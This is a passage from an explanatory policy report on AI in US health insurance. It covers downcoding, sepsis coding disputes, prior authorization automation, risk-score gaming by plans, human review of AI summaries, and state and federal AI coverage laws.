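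| Aetna | Reviews some level 4 and 5 visits; expanded from 12 states to all its commercial states except Louisiana | Plans to extend it to Medicare Advantage |
| Anthem Blue Cross of California | Reviews visits before payment and may reduce them | Postponed to June 2026 during a state review |
| Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts | From November 2025, reviews doctors who bill levels 4 and 5 far more than their peers | In force |
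| Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Illinois | From July 2026, pays less when it judges the billed level unsupported | In force; state limits start in 2028 |

The pauses and Cigna's retreat in Maryland came after regulators intervened. The Peterson Health Technology Institute says several plans, which it doesn't name, have paused, delayed or rescinded such policies after opposition from providers and scrutiny from states.

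In Illinois, one suburban pediatrician estimated that the insurer had recently lowered about 40 percent of his higher-level sick visits. A Chicago practice that includes psychiatrists reported about 2,400 reductions in July. Providers there said the insurer had not asked for their records first. These figures come from the practices themselves, and practices with heavy losses are the most likely to contact a reporter. The insurer has not confirmed that it uses AI, and a simple rule based on diagnosis codes could produce the same cuts.

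Hospitals and insurers have a similar dispute over payment for whole stays. Jefferson Health sued Aetna in April 2026, alleging that the insurer automatically pays for short inpatient stays at the lower observation rate, even when doctors have documented the need for inpatient care. The American Hospital Association says insurers often reverse such cuts on appeal and considers this proof of waste, but it gives no reversal rate.

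### Practices that never bought the tools

Downcoding can reduce payments to a practice that has no scribe and has not changed its billing. In an invented example, two practices each see 1,000 patients from one plan, and one of them buys a scribe. The plan responds by paying for a tenth of all level 4 visits at the level 3 rate, which saves it $40.42 per downcoded visit at Medicare's rates.

| | Practice with a scribe | Practice without |
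|---|---|---|
| Level 4 visits billed before | 450 | 450 |
| Level 4 visits billed after | 550 | 450 |
| Cut to level 3 by the plan | 55 | 45 |
| Level 4 visits paid | 495 | 405 |
| Change in income | +$1,819 | −$1,819 |

The plan spends the same amount as before, but the second practice now pays for the first one's gain. The first practice can also use its fuller notes to win back some of its 55 visits.

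Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts says its policy targets only outliers. Such a policy would spare the second practice unless its patients really were unusually sick, so the harm depends on how an insurer designs its cuts. The Peterson Health Technology Institute says that insurers' responses may disproportionately harm non-adopters, but it does not measure the effect.

It is easier to tell which practices are at risk than how much they could lose. ASTP finds that small, rural and independent hospitals lag in adopting predictive AI. *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, puts use at 86 percent of hospitals that belong to a system and 37 percent of independent ones. Daniel Polsky, a health economist at Johns Hopkins University, expects the most sophisticated providers to win, not a lone doctor in a neighbourhood short of care.

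The National Rural Health Association told Healthcare Brew that rural hospitals already struggle to answer denials because they have fewer staff. It said AI would be a concern if insurers' use of it leads to more denials.

### When a fever counts as sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and two definitions are in use. The older, broader one requires a suspected infection and at least two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a fast heartbeat, fast breathing, or an abnormal white blood cell count. The narrower one, published in 2016, requires an infection that is damaging organs, shown by a rise of at least two points on a score that covers six organ systems. More patients meet the broad definition before they deteriorate, while those who meet the narrow one are in the most danger.

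Suppose a 58-year-old man comes to hospital with a kidney infection. His temperature is 38.7°C and his pulse is 105, but his breathing, white cell count and organ function are normal. The payment weights below are invented.

| | Hospital's software | Insurer's software |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Broad | Narrow |
| What it finds | Infection and two of the four signs | Infection and no organ damage |
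| Diagnosis for the bill | Sepsis | Kidney infection |
| Payment weight | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Payment at Medicare's base rates | $13,099 | $7,277 |

Both programs read the chart correctly, so more accurate software would not remove the $5,822 difference. The hospital and the insurer could write one definition into their contract, but each would bargain for the definition that suits it.

Centene's complaint about feverish patients and sepsis might describe either upcoding or correct coding, as the example shows. Fever is only one of four signs, so a hospital that billed every feverish patient for sepsis would be wrong under both definitions. But fever tends to speed up the heart, so many feverish patients with an infection meet the broad definition. A hospital that began using software to apply that definition to every chart could report a sudden increase in sepsis without any false entries. In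 the remark CNA quotes, Centene's chief executive didn't say how many patients were involved or which definition either side used. Providence, a chain of 51 hospitals, told CNA that its AI tools represent its services accurately and lead to more precise payment.

The dispute over payment needn't affect treatment. Doctors give this man antibiotics within hours, and the insurer reviews the bill after he has gone home. But if he owes 20 percent of the price, the sepsis diagnosis costs him $1,164 more.

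Treatment can change if the hospital's software also alerts doctors during the stay. An early warning could save a patient who is about to deteriorate, or it could lead to unnecessary fluids and tests for one who is not. Either effect would come from the hospital's tool, even if the insurer paid every bill in full. The insurer's definition could affect care only indirectly, for instance if unpaid bills led the hospital to cut staff. Researchers could look for such changes by comparing antibiotic use, intensive care and deaths before and after a hospital adopts the tool, much as Wennberg and colleagues compared anaemia diagnoses with transfusions.

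This kind of conflict could also arise outside the United States, wherever payment rises with the recorded severity of illness and a separate organization checks the bill. The Peterson Health Technology Institute reports that each bill costs far more to process in the United States than in comparable countries, which it attributes to payment and documentation rules that differ between health plans. A country with one set of rules would avoid many disputes over forms, but could still have disputes over which fevers count as sepsis.

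### Software for patients

Patients have begun to use software of their own to appeal denials. Stateline's *AI vs. AI* describes two services. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit in North Carolina, offers a free tool that reads a denial letter, searches the patient's policy and outside medical research, and drafts an appeal. Sheer Health, a company, uses AI and human staff to answer questions about bills for free, and charges a fee to handle disputes.

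The evidence that these services work is mostly anecdotal. Mathew Evins, a 68-year-old in Florida, learned 48 hours before back surgery that his insurer wouldn't cover it. An appeal with his doctor failed, and so did a letter he wrote with a chatbot. Sheer Health then found a coding error in his records and dealt with the insurer, which approved the surgery about three weeks later. A more persuasive letter would probably not have helped, because someone had to find the error in his records.

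Stateline gives no success rate for either service. Even if it did, the rate would be hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people who seek out such a service may have stronger cases or be more determined than others.

The tools could help many patients even if their appeal letters were no better than average. According to a KFF analysis that Stateline cites, patients appeal fewer than 1 percent of health coverage denials and lose more than half of those appeals. Patients therefore overturn fewer than 5 of every 1,000 denials. If free software raised appeals to 100 per 1,000 denials and only a fifth succeeded, 20 patients would win. The insurer would also have at least ten times as many appeals to answer, and might automate its replies.

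Carmel Shachar, who teaches health law at Harvard, worries that patients can't supervise the software. A letter may look impressive but misstate the medical facts, which could lose an appeal that a plainer letter would have won. She also doubts that pitting two programs against each other over a patient's care is a satisfying outcome, and fears "an AI-enabled treadmill that just speeds up".

### Harm to patients, by type of evidence

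Evidence of harm falls into three classes. Harm is measured if someone has counted it from records, reported if patients or clinicians describe it, and inferred if it follows from payment rules or forecasts. Most of the evidence below is of reported harm, and little of it distinguishes the effects of AI from those of older kinds of review.

| Harm | Best evidence | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 26% of patients with denied claims had significant delays | Reported; not specific to AI |
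| Treatment not received | 24% of the same patients could not get recommended care | Reported; not specific to AI |
| Higher bills | 55% of the same patients paid more than they expected | Reported; not specific to AI |
| Higher bills because of scribes | A higher visit level raises the patient's share | Inferred |
| Higher premiums | Insurers' actuaries rank AI-enabled billing as the top cost driver for 2027 | Inferred |
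| Lost clinician time | 13 hours a week per physician on prior authorization | Reported; not specific to AI |

The patients' answers come from a KFF survey that Carroll (2025) presented to state legislators. In the same survey, 24 percent said their health had declined. These are serious harms, and patients are a better source than any claims database on whether they went without care. But the survey can't show which denials involved software, or whether patients fared better when people did all the reviewing.

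Doctors give a similar account. In an AMA survey of 1,000 practising physicians, over 90 percent said that prior authorization delays care, and 82 percent said it sometimes leads patients to abandon treatment. Twenty-nine percent of the doctors said it had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients. Each doctor sees many patients, so the share of patients harmed must be far lower.

In the survey's best-known finding, 61 percent of the physicians said they feared that insurers' unregulated AI was increasing denials. Lubell (2025), in an article published by the AMA, presents this fear as fact in the title, *How AI is leading to more prior authorization denials*. Carroll describes the finding as concern that AI "increases/will increase" denial rates, so some of the doctors may have been worried only about the future. Doctors are also poorly placed to know whether AI is increasing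 denials, because most insurers don't tell them when AI was involved in a refusal.

Evidence that scribes raise patients' bills is mixed. In the JAMA study of five academic centres, scribes were associated with $167 more revenue per clinician per month and about one extra visit every two weeks. Two extra visits a month at Medicare's level 3 rate would bring in $190, so the extra visits alone could account for the increase. The study gives little evidence that individual patients paid more. The evidence for higher bills is stronger at health systems where scribes raised the billing level of visits.

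People who never see a doctor with a scribe would share the cost through their premiums. AJMC (2026) describes a survey of actuaries at 27 health plans, who raised their estimate of cost growth in employer plans for 2026 from 8.5 to 9.0 percent. Their reasons included heavier use of care, providers' contract rates, drug costs and coding intensity. They ranked AI-enabled billing first among the causes of rising costs for 2027, but that ranking is a forecast, and their employers benefit if the public blames hospitals for higher premiums. Still, insurers set premiums based on such forecasts, so members could pay for the expected increase even if the actual increase turned out to be smaller.

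The AMA's physicians also reported the 13 hours a week of lost time, which include work by their staff. Automation could reduce this burden for practices that can afford it. Marc Douek, co-owner of Renew Wellness, says that without its software the chain would "have to just turn people away".

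## Changes to the systems themselves

An insurer or a hospital can change its software, the data the software receives or the target it works towards. Which change helps depends on the cause of the harm. A better target can replace a bad proxy, and shared data can supply missing information. If the two sides' interests truly conflict, though, better software may only help each side pursue its own interests more effectively.

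### Coverage rules that software can read

Many requests fail because the practice doesn't know what the plan requires, or leaves something out. Shared, machine-readable criteria are meant to supply this missing information. Lenert, Lane and Wehbe (2023), in *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?*, describe the Da Vinci Project, an effort by the health-data standards body HL7 to automate prior authorization. For the woman with back pain, it would work like this:

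1. Her doctor orders an MRI. The practice's record system checks with the plan's system that she is covered.
2. The plan's system returns either its rule, in a standard language that the practice's software can run, or a form that the software fills in from her record.
3. The practice's system sends the request with the supporting data. Because of a 1996 federal law and old claims systems, software must translate this message into a billing format and may have to translate it back.

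If the plan sends the doctor the rule itself, she can see what it requires before she asks for anything. A form is easier to build but shows her less. Lenert and colleagues add that neither version links to the evidence behind the rule.

Early reports on speed are encouraging. Pennic (2026), in *Humana and athenahealth Expand Nationwide FHIR-Based Electronic Prior Authorization Across 180,000 Clinicians*, reports that the insurer Humana and the records company athenahealth resolve over 70 percent of requests "touch-free", though resolved doesn't necessarily mean approved. Hughes (2026), in *Epic debuts instant prior authorization checks at 4 health systems*, reports that the records company Epic has started instant checks at four health systems and says they should speed up approvals.

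In June 2025, more than 50 health plans pledged to simplify prior authorization. One goal is to answer at least 80 percent of electronic requests in real time by 2027, but only when the documentation is complete, which excludes many of the requests that most need help. Eight of the plans declined the technology commitment, according to AcademyHealth (2026), an organization for health-services researchers. The Peterson Health Technology Institute says only 40 percent of prior authorization transactions are automated, and most still go by phone, fax or other manual means.

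Lenert and colleagues think written rules are adequate for cheap diagnostic tests with clear criteria, or for expensive drugs that patients may have only after trying others. Rules work poorly for judging trends, such as whether a patient is still improving or a treatment has stopped working.

When a rule is published, providers also know exactly what to write. If a plan covers an MRI only after six weeks of failed treatment, software can remind a doctor to record the treatment, or it can insert a standard sentence about it whether or not it took place. Participants in the Peterson workshop worried that AI-written justifications would raise approval rates and spending.

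### The Cleveland Clinic pilot

The strongest published claims for shared data are about approval software that Optum Rx built with Surescripts, a health information network, and tested with the Cleveland Clinic. When a doctor signs a prescription, the system retrieves details such as lab results, diagnosis and earlier drugs from the patient's record. If these details meet the criteria, it approves the request within seconds. It can't refuse requests. Those it can't verify go back to the older process, according to *Automating prior authorization without AI* (Myshko, 2026).

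The pilot began with GLP-1 drugs for type 2 diabetes. The table combines figures from Optum's *Automating the prior authorization process* (2024), Surescripts, and Healthcare Innovation's *Surescripts Report Highlights Data Quality, Automation Improvements in E-Prescribing*. The 2025 figures in the first three rows also include a second health system, Fairview.

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
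| Appeals | 88% fewer | 17% lower rate |
| Denials for missing information | 68% fewer | 11% lower rate |
| Requests that prescribers abandoned | From 31% to 25% | From 22% to 4% |
| Requests approved automatically | 25% | 34% |

The companies that sell the system reported all these results, and they give percentages without the number of appeals behind them. A fall from 25 appeals to 3 would produce the 88 percent figure. Optum's figures cover April to June 2024, but Surescripts says the pilot ran from August to October.

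The effects on appeals and denials were much smaller in 2025. The system then covered over 100 medications, according to Surescripts, up from just over 20 in the pilot. The baseline for comparison may also have changed. Either way, the 2025 figures are a better guide to what another hospital could expect. Myshko reports that GLP-1 prescriptions go through more easily for diabetes than for weight loss, where payers' policies vary and the patient's record may lack the needed evidence.

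Surescripts also reports that automation produced 62 percent of approvals in the pilot and approved 25 percent of applicable requests. If both figures cover the same requests, only about 40 percent were approved, automatically or otherwise. The published figures don't show how many of the patients without approval needed the drug.

Finally, Cleveland Clinic's *Automated Data Retrieval Expedites Prior Authorization Process* states that the system isn't AI. The article describes retrieval as "all or nothing", so if the software finds only four of five required items, staff must complete the request by hand. The pilot is therefore evidence that shared data can reduce paperwork disputes, but it provides little evidence about language models used to argue for or against a treatment.

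### Deciding during the visit

A more ambitious project would use an ambient scribe to get prior authorization while the patient is still in the room. Abridge (2025), a scribe company, announced the project with Highmark Health, which owns an insurer and a network of 14 hospitals. The scribe drafts the documentation for the request and helps the doctor meet the health plan's requirements during the visit.

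Common ownership reduces the conflict of interest between insurer and hospital. When Highmark's insurer refuses to cover treatment at a Highmark hospital, one part of the company saves money that another part loses. But Highmark plans to offer the system to other providers too, and the conflict would remain there. Common ownership also doesn't align the company's interests with the patient's, because the company keeps her premium and may still gain by treating her less.

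The project has not yet published results. In Gale (2025), *Highmark Health & AHN's Grand Vision for AI-Driven RCM*, Highmark's chief analytics officer calls the idea "conceptually super simple, tactically really challenging". The main difficulty is extending it beyond a few procedures, because coverage policies are long and differ between groups and clients. Abridge has since announced similar work with Availity, a network that connects many insurers and providers, but describes goals rather than results.

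Prompts during a visit could also hide disagreements. In the dispute over physical therapy, the software would show the doctor that the plan will approve 12 of the 18 sessions immediately. If she then asks for 12, the plan records an approval and no denial. The patient may not need the other six sessions, or the doctor may have dropped them to avoid an argument. A plan that judged the tool by the denial rate would count both cases as successes.

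### Why faster exchange can't settle medical necessity

The Peterson Health Technology Institute sorts requests by whether the paperwork is complete and whether the treatment meets the plan's clinical criteria. Its own examples show what faster exchange can do for each type:

| | Meets the clinical criteria | Clinically disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperwork complete** | MRI for documented back pain: approve at once | 18 therapy sessions where the guideline supports 12: approve 12, dispute 6 |
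| **Paperwork incomplete** | Follow-up scan with a missing document: prompt the doctor for it | Off-label cancer drug with gaps in the file: fill the gaps, then dispute the drug |

Shared data can move requests from the bottom row to the top, but not from the right column to the left, because in the right column the two sides disagree about the treatment rather than the facts. Suppose the plan and the doctor have the same complete record for the woman with back pain. The plan covers therapy until a patient can manage daily tasks, and she can. Her doctor wants to continue until she can sleep without pain. If the record arrived in one second instead of five days, the plan would refuse sooner, and the two would still disagree about how long therapy should last.

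Common data formats don't remove this problem, because plans define medical necessity differently. The same request can be routine for one plan and contentious for another. Lenert and colleagues note that patients, payers and providers value outcomes differently, and that the current process can balance their interests only through appeals and sometimes lawsuits.

They propose having panels of clinicians and patient representatives judge real cases, then training a model to reproduce the panels' consensus. Practices would send every payer the same standard set of data, and a public body would certify each model against cases that national clinical leaders had judged. The model would learn from independent judgments instead of an insurer's past denials, which are a bad proxy. The insurer would also have less control over the model's target.

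Lenert and colleagues propose this but report no trial of it. The panels would still have to decide how much spending a given amount of pain relief justifies, and insurers would have to accept their decisions. A panel could also reach a consensus by outvoting its patient members.

### Risk scores that are harder to inflate

Medicare's risk score is a bad proxy for illness partly because plans report the diagnoses that raise it. In 2024, Medicare's administrators removed two conditions, protein-calorie malnutrition and angina, from the payment formula. They also gave the same weight to related diagnoses, such as diabetes with and without complications. *Strategic Feature Selection* examines when to remove a diagnosis and when to keep it but pay less for it.

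The study assumes that reporting extra diagnoses gets steadily harder. For a single diagnosis, let w be the payment for each report, a the number of extra reports, and h a measure of how fast the difficulty grows. The plan chooses a to maximize its profit from exaggeration:

profit = w·a − ½h·a²

The plan's best choice is a = w/h, which costs Medicare w²/h. Halving the payment per diagnosis, w, therefore cuts the cost of exaggeration by three-quarters, but it also underpays the plan for members who really have the disease.

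In an invented example, 10 of a plan's 100 members have a disease that costs $4,000 a year to treat, and h is 500.

| Payment per diagnosis | False diagnoses | Paid for false diagnoses | Underpaid for sick members | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 8 | $32,000 | $0 | $32,000 |
| $2,000 | 4 | $8,000 | $20,000 | $28,000 |
| $0 (removed) | 0 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

Here, halving the payment is better than paying in full or removing the diagnosis. Removal becomes more attractive if another diagnosis that is harder to exaggerate identifies mostly the same patients. The study shrinks payments with ridge regression, a standard statistical method in which one setting controls how strongly all the weights shrink. Ridge regression works best here when the remaining diagnoses are about equally easy to exaggerate, so a policymaker should choose the list of diagnoses and the amount of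 shrinkage together.

In the Medicare Advantage case study, 30 groups of diagnoses occurred in the simulated population. A formula that kept 25 of them, with suitable shrinkage, had about 40 percent less error after gaming than one that kept and shrank all 30. It also had less error than a published proposal to remove the ten groups that contribute most to higher coding intensity. Six of those ten occurred in the data, and the 25-group formula kept all six.

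These results depend on strong assumptions. The simulation treats Medicare's published weights as the true cost of each disease, so it can't reveal errors in the weights. It also assumes that policymakers know how easy each diagnosis is to exaggerate, that a given diagnosis is equally easy for every plan to exaggerate, and that plans respond only once.

The study partly relaxes the assumption about knowledge. If Medicare knew exactly how easy exaggeration was, it could keep the full weights and subtract the expected exaggeration from every payment. In one small example where the ease of exaggeration could lie anywhere within a fivefold range, the worst-case excess error was 1.00 for subtraction and 0.64 for shrinking the weights. Medicare's across-the-board cut of 5.9 percent probably has a similar weakness, because it is the same for plans that exaggerate a lot and plans that don't.

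The case study measures payment accuracy, not patient outcomes. In the example above, halving the payment means each sick member costs the plan $4,000 and brings in $2,000. The plan then has less reason to exaggerate but more reason to avoid sick people, which is the pressure migration that Medi-Sim produced with audits.

### Choosing which plans to audit

If Medicare can't prevent plans from exaggerating how sick their members are, it can look for exaggeration, but auditors need to know where to start. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide. The plan that reports the most disease isn't necessarily the one that exaggerates most, because its members may really be sicker. The first two rows of the table come from the paper's example, and the third follows from its formula.

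| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members who have the disease | 5% | 12% |
| Members the plan reports as having it | 10% | 14% |
| Share the plan would report among Plan 1's members | 10% | 7% |

An auditor sees only the second row and would suspect Plan 2, although Plan 1 exaggerates more. Chang and colleagues prove that an auditor can't tell from the reported rates alone how willing a plan is to exaggerate, because nobody knows the true rates. But under certain assumptions, an auditor can rank the plans by estimating the third row. The auditor trains a model on all the plans' records to predict how each plan would report patients with given characteristics, then keeps the patients the same, switches the plan and compares the predicted rates.

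Chang and colleagues tested this method on 20 simulated organizations. When the organizations' patients differed strongly, the best version found 86 percent of the five worst offenders within seven audits, compared with 52 percent for a standard method that searches for unusual records. When the patients were alike, that version lost its advantage, but two other versions still did better than the standard method. Ranking organizations by payments alone did worse than a random order when the differences were largest.

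The test on real data is much weaker. Chang and colleagues lacked private plans' claims, so they ranked U.S. states by how readily providers in traditional Medicare diagnosed diabetes, using a sample of 37,893 people. States where providers diagnosed it more readily tended to have more for-profit providers, which fits the suspicion that such providers exaggerate more. But the strongest of the five correlations they list was only 0.29, and only one was statistically significant. They compared the ranking with 104 state statistics, and about five of those would be significant by chance alone.

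The ranking can also wrongly flag an organization. If a plan's doctors look harder for diabetes and find real cases, the method counts the extra diagnoses as exaggeration. The method also depends on accurate patient characteristics, but in the Medicare test these included earlier diagnoses, which a provider could have exaggerated too. Chang and colleagues recommend running the method alongside existing audits, without acting on its results, before adopting it.

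### What the human reviewer sees

Insurers often answer criticism of their software by saying that a medical professional makes every final denial. This safeguard depends on what the professional reads. Suppose the woman with back pain has had 12 therapy sessions, and the plan is reviewing the other six. Software condenses her file to three true statements: she has completed 12 sessions, her pain has eased, and the guideline supports 12. The summary leaves out a therapist's note that she still can't climb the stairs to her bedroom, and a reviewer who reads only the summary has no reason to look for it.

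Mello and colleagues worry that such summaries give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. Some facts may also be missing from the data. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) notes that tools for judging when patients can leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data on who could help them at home.

The evidence that reviewers follow such cues is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites automation bias in medical diagnosis, but the effect may be larger or smaller in insurance review. Mello and colleagues raise the concern that summaries could steer reviewers, but they don't present a measurement of this effect.

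An insurer could use closed cases to measure how summaries affect reviewers' decisions. It would randomly give reviewers the full file alone, the file with an accurate summary, or the file with a summary that omits one decisive fact. If reviewers in the third group refused more often than those in the first, the summary would be affecting their decisions.

In a January 2026 Health Affairs article, Mello and colleagues propose having insurers attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals and keep its summaries and denial recommendations out of complex reviews. Mello and colleagues accept that this saves less time. If reading the whole file takes 20 minutes longer and a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, the safeguard adds $50 to each disputed case, about as much as a plan now spends on an entire round of review.

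The proposal would give the reviewer information that a summary can remove, but it could fail in three ways:

- The reviewer knows that software approved the easy cases, so a file's arrival on her desk already suggests refusal. The insurer could mix in some requests that the software was ready to approve, at the price of delaying those patients.
- An attestation is hard to check unless the insurer records what the reviewer opened and for how long. Such records are how outsiders learned that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each PxDx denial.
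- A full file doesn't change the reviewer's incentives. If her manager judges her by how closely she follows the software, she has reason to find support for its answer.

### A monitoring plan for two organizations

Mello and colleagues also reviewed the products that AI vendors advertise online. Most serve either insurers or providers, and the insurers' tools mainly support utilization review. Some newer vendors sell to both sides, with standard data exchange and a shared framework for decisions. Advertising can't show how accurate the products are, and many insurers don't document the accuracy of the tools they use. One large insurer has adopted 1,000 tools, which Mello and colleagues consider too many for meaningful oversight.

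When a product serves one side, its buyer tends to measure results for that side. An insurer and a hospital could instead follow the same patients through both systems. They would track each order by a single number from the doctor's first request to the patient's outcome, including orders the doctor reduced or dropped after a prompt.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
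| Wrongful denials | Independent clinicians re-review a random sample | Reviewers who know the first decision may repeat it |
| Time to treatment | Days from the doctor's order to treatment | The average omits patients who never get treated |
| Abandoned care | Orders with no treatment after 90 days, plus calls to a sample of patients | Some patients recovered or went elsewhere |
| Health outcomes | Pain, walking, emergency visits and deaths, chosen to suit the treatment | Sicker patients do worse whatever the software does |

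The random sample matters most, because appeals cover only the cases that someone chose to contest. The federal inspectors' figure of 13 percent wrongful denials in Medicare Advantage came from such a sample. If the two organizations reviewed 400 randomly chosen denials and got the same result, they could put the true rate between about 10 and 16 percent. They should also review some approvals again, so that the insurer learns how often it pays for unnecessary care. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* finds that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests in 2025 and insurers on the federal marketplace denied 18 percent, but these public figures can't replace the reviews because they don't show how many denials were wrong.

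Time to treatment and abandonment need to be measured together. Suppose eight patients get treatment after 5 days and two after 40, for an average of 12 days. If those two give up before being treated, the average falls to 5 days and the system appears to have improved. Following every request is feasible, at least for drugs. AJMC's *Treatment Delays, Denials More Common in Prescriptions Initially Rejected* (2026) describes an analysis that traced 205,896 rejected prescription fills to a final decision. Insurers eventually approved 54 percent, but only 7 percent on the same day.

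Health outcomes are the hardest to interpret and the main reason for the hospital and insurer to cooperate. The hospital has notes on patients' pain and walking, and the insurer can see claims from other hospitals and pharmacies. They could separate the software's effect from differences between patients by introducing it clinic by clinic in random order and comparing clinics that have it with those still waiting.

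Monitoring supplies missing information and can expose a bad proxy, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Either organization could stop sharing data once the results became embarrassing, so they would need to agree in advance that an independent body will hold the data and publish the results. They could also agree to financial penalties for wrongful denials. If re-review covers one denial in 20, the insurer would have to forfeit 20 times what it saved on each wrongful denial in the sample to make such denials unprofitable on average. For therapy worth $600, the penalty would be $12,000, and few insurers would sign such a contract voluntarily.

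## Laws, payment rules and oversight

A law can impose terms that few insurers or hospitals would accept in a contract. As of December 2026, most American rules on AI in coverage decisions govern who may refuse care, while others cover what insurers must disclose and how quickly they must answer. Very few change who makes money from a refusal or a higher billing code.

### Who may refuse care

Federal rules require Medicare Advantage plans to judge each patient individually. Under the regulation, quoted by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), a plan must base its decision on Medicare's coverage criteria, the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, CMS added that a plan may use an algorithm to help but remains responsible for complying with the rules, according to the Heart Rhythm Society (2024).

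KFF explains that these rules forbid using software that ignores individual circumstances to decide medical necessity, and that a health care professional must review each denial made on medical grounds. A plan therefore can't stop paying for a patient's nursing home stay on day 17 merely because software forecast a stay of 16.6 days from similar patients. It could still use the forecast to choose which patients' files a reviewer opens on day 16.

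State laws differ more in their wording. The table compares California's SB 1120 (2024), Maryland's House Bill 820 (2025), Texas's Senate Bill 815, Nebraska's Legislative Bill 77 (2025) and Arizona's House Bill 2175 (2025).

| State | Limit on software | Who must decide |
|---|---|---|
| California | May not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed professional who has considered the patient's history and her doctor's recommendation |
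| Maryland | May not "deny, delay, or modify" care | A physician, or a panel that includes one |
| Texas | May not make a refusal "wholly or partly" | A qualified human reviewer |
| Nebraska | May not be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care | A physician, or a peer if the request came from another kind of clinician |
| Arizona | None; the law doesn't mention AI | The medical director, who may not "rely solely" on others' recommendations |

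Suppose review software marks six extra sessions of physical therapy as outside the guideline, and a company doctor signs the refusal ten seconds later. The patient has a strong complaint under California's law, because nobody can weigh her history and her doctor's recommendation in ten seconds. Arizona's law requires independent medical judgment, which is also hard to exercise that quickly. In Nebraska, the plan could argue that the software wasn't the sole basis for the refusal because a physician agreed.

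The Texas law is harder to interpret. As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* restricted AI only when it was the sole basis for a refusal. Another draft, also titled *S.B. No. 815*, would have barred software from suggesting a refusal. The final law bars software from "partly" making a refusal, so a court might have to decide whether software has done so when a doctor follows its recommendation.

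An earlier version of Arizona's law would have barred insurers from using AI to deny care on medical grounds. The enacted law is instead a rule about people, and it applies to any recommendation, including one from a nurse or a simple list of approved treatments. It would therefore cover batch denials like Cigna's if the insurer made them on medical grounds.

These laws may change practice less than their wording suggests. In *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials*, a 2026 presentation from Maryland's insurance regulator, Kwei notes that only physicians could issue such refusals in the state long before its AI law. The large insurers also say their software only approves requests.

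The laws don't restrict automated approvals, and they contain few rules on how software sorts the remaining requests. Texas expressly allows software for "administrative support", which an insurer could take to include choosing which requests its staff will examine. California and Maryland forbid software to delay care. Holding a request for a human reviewer delays care, but both states also require a person to make every refusal, so some requests have to wait.

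California also forbids software from basing a decision solely on group data. This rule would prohibit a forecast that gave every hip-fracture patient 14 days. It might allow a forecast that also used the patient's age and living situation, even if a manager then treated that forecast as a deadline.

Most state laws of this kind cover only decisions about medical necessity. An insurer that lowers a visit's billing code from level 4 to level 3 is disputing the code rather than the need for care, so these laws may not apply. They could also encourage insurers to describe a medical refusal as a coding problem, which would be another form of pressure migration.

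### Patients whom state law can't reach

The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) generally exempts private employers' self-insured plans, in which the employer pays the claims, from state insurance law. Two workers in Texas could therefore have cards from the same insurer but different rights if one's employer buys insurance and the other's only hires the insurer to process claims.

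| Coverage | Main rule on who decides |
|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Federal: individual circumstances, with professional review of medical denials |
| Medicaid managed care | Federal: "an individual" with suitable expertise makes each refusal; states can add terms through contracts |
| Self-insured private employer plan | Federal: a "full and fair" review, with no guidance on what that means for AI |
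| Insurance bought by a person or employer | State law, above a federal minimum |

According to KFF, employers must also act in their members' interest and monitor their vendors, but courts and regulators have rarely applied this duty to health plans. People with private coverage of either kind can appeal to an independent reviewer. KFF Health News' *AI Streamlines Prior Authorizations And Billing But Raises Costs* (2026) cites an analysis in which such reviewers overturned 30 to 78 percent of the denials that reached them.

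Federal officials are also trying to override state AI laws. In 2025, congressional Republicans failed to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Trump administration then published a framework asking Congress to replace "cumbersome" state laws with national standards.

The framework is a set of recommendations, and an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the five laws remain in force unless Congress or a court acts. The administration says states should keep general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers, but it is unclear whether a ban on AI denials counts as one. Arizona's law looks the safest of the five because it regulates medical directors and doesn't mention AI.

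### What insurers must disclose

Nebraska requires insurers to tell the regulator, providers, patients and the public whether they use AI in utilization review. A notice like this has little value when most insurers use AI for something, and a patient can't learn from it whether software affected her own request.

Since October 2025, Maryland has required insurers to report whether software was used in making each type of refusal. ResourcePro's *Maryland Updates Insurance Carrier Reporting* gives January 30, 2026 as the deadline for the first quarterly report on the new form, so insurers should have filed several by December. The results will depend on how insurers interpret "used in making". If software chose the file and wrote the summary, but a physician signed the refusal, one insurer might answer yes and another no.

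The model bulletin of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together state insurance regulators, reaches further into insurers' internal controls. The association adopted it in 2023, and 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026. It applies to all kinds of insurance that states regulate and tells insurers to:

- keep written policies on how they use AI
- control the risk of harmful outcomes and supervise outside vendors
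- be ready to give regulators information on testing, audits and results

The bulletin mainly explains how existing law applies to AI and doesn't ban any particular use, so its value depends on whether regulators ask for the information and understand it. Kwei reports that the commissioners have drafted a tool for examining insurers' AI systems and that Maryland is helping to test it.

Some older forms of disclosure are more useful to a doctor who wants to contest a refusal. California insurers must give the clinical reasons, the criteria they used, and the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can then argue the patient's case to someone with the power to change the decision.

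Arizona, by contrast, has loosened one requirement. According to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*, the medical director no longer has to sign the written denial, but the insurer must keep an internal record of who was responsible.

### How quickly plans must answer

CMS-0057-F, a federal rule finalized in 2024, gives health plans 72 hours to answer urgent prior authorization requests and seven days for others. By January 1, 2027, plans must also offer an electronic interface that lets providers' software look up requirements and receive decisions.

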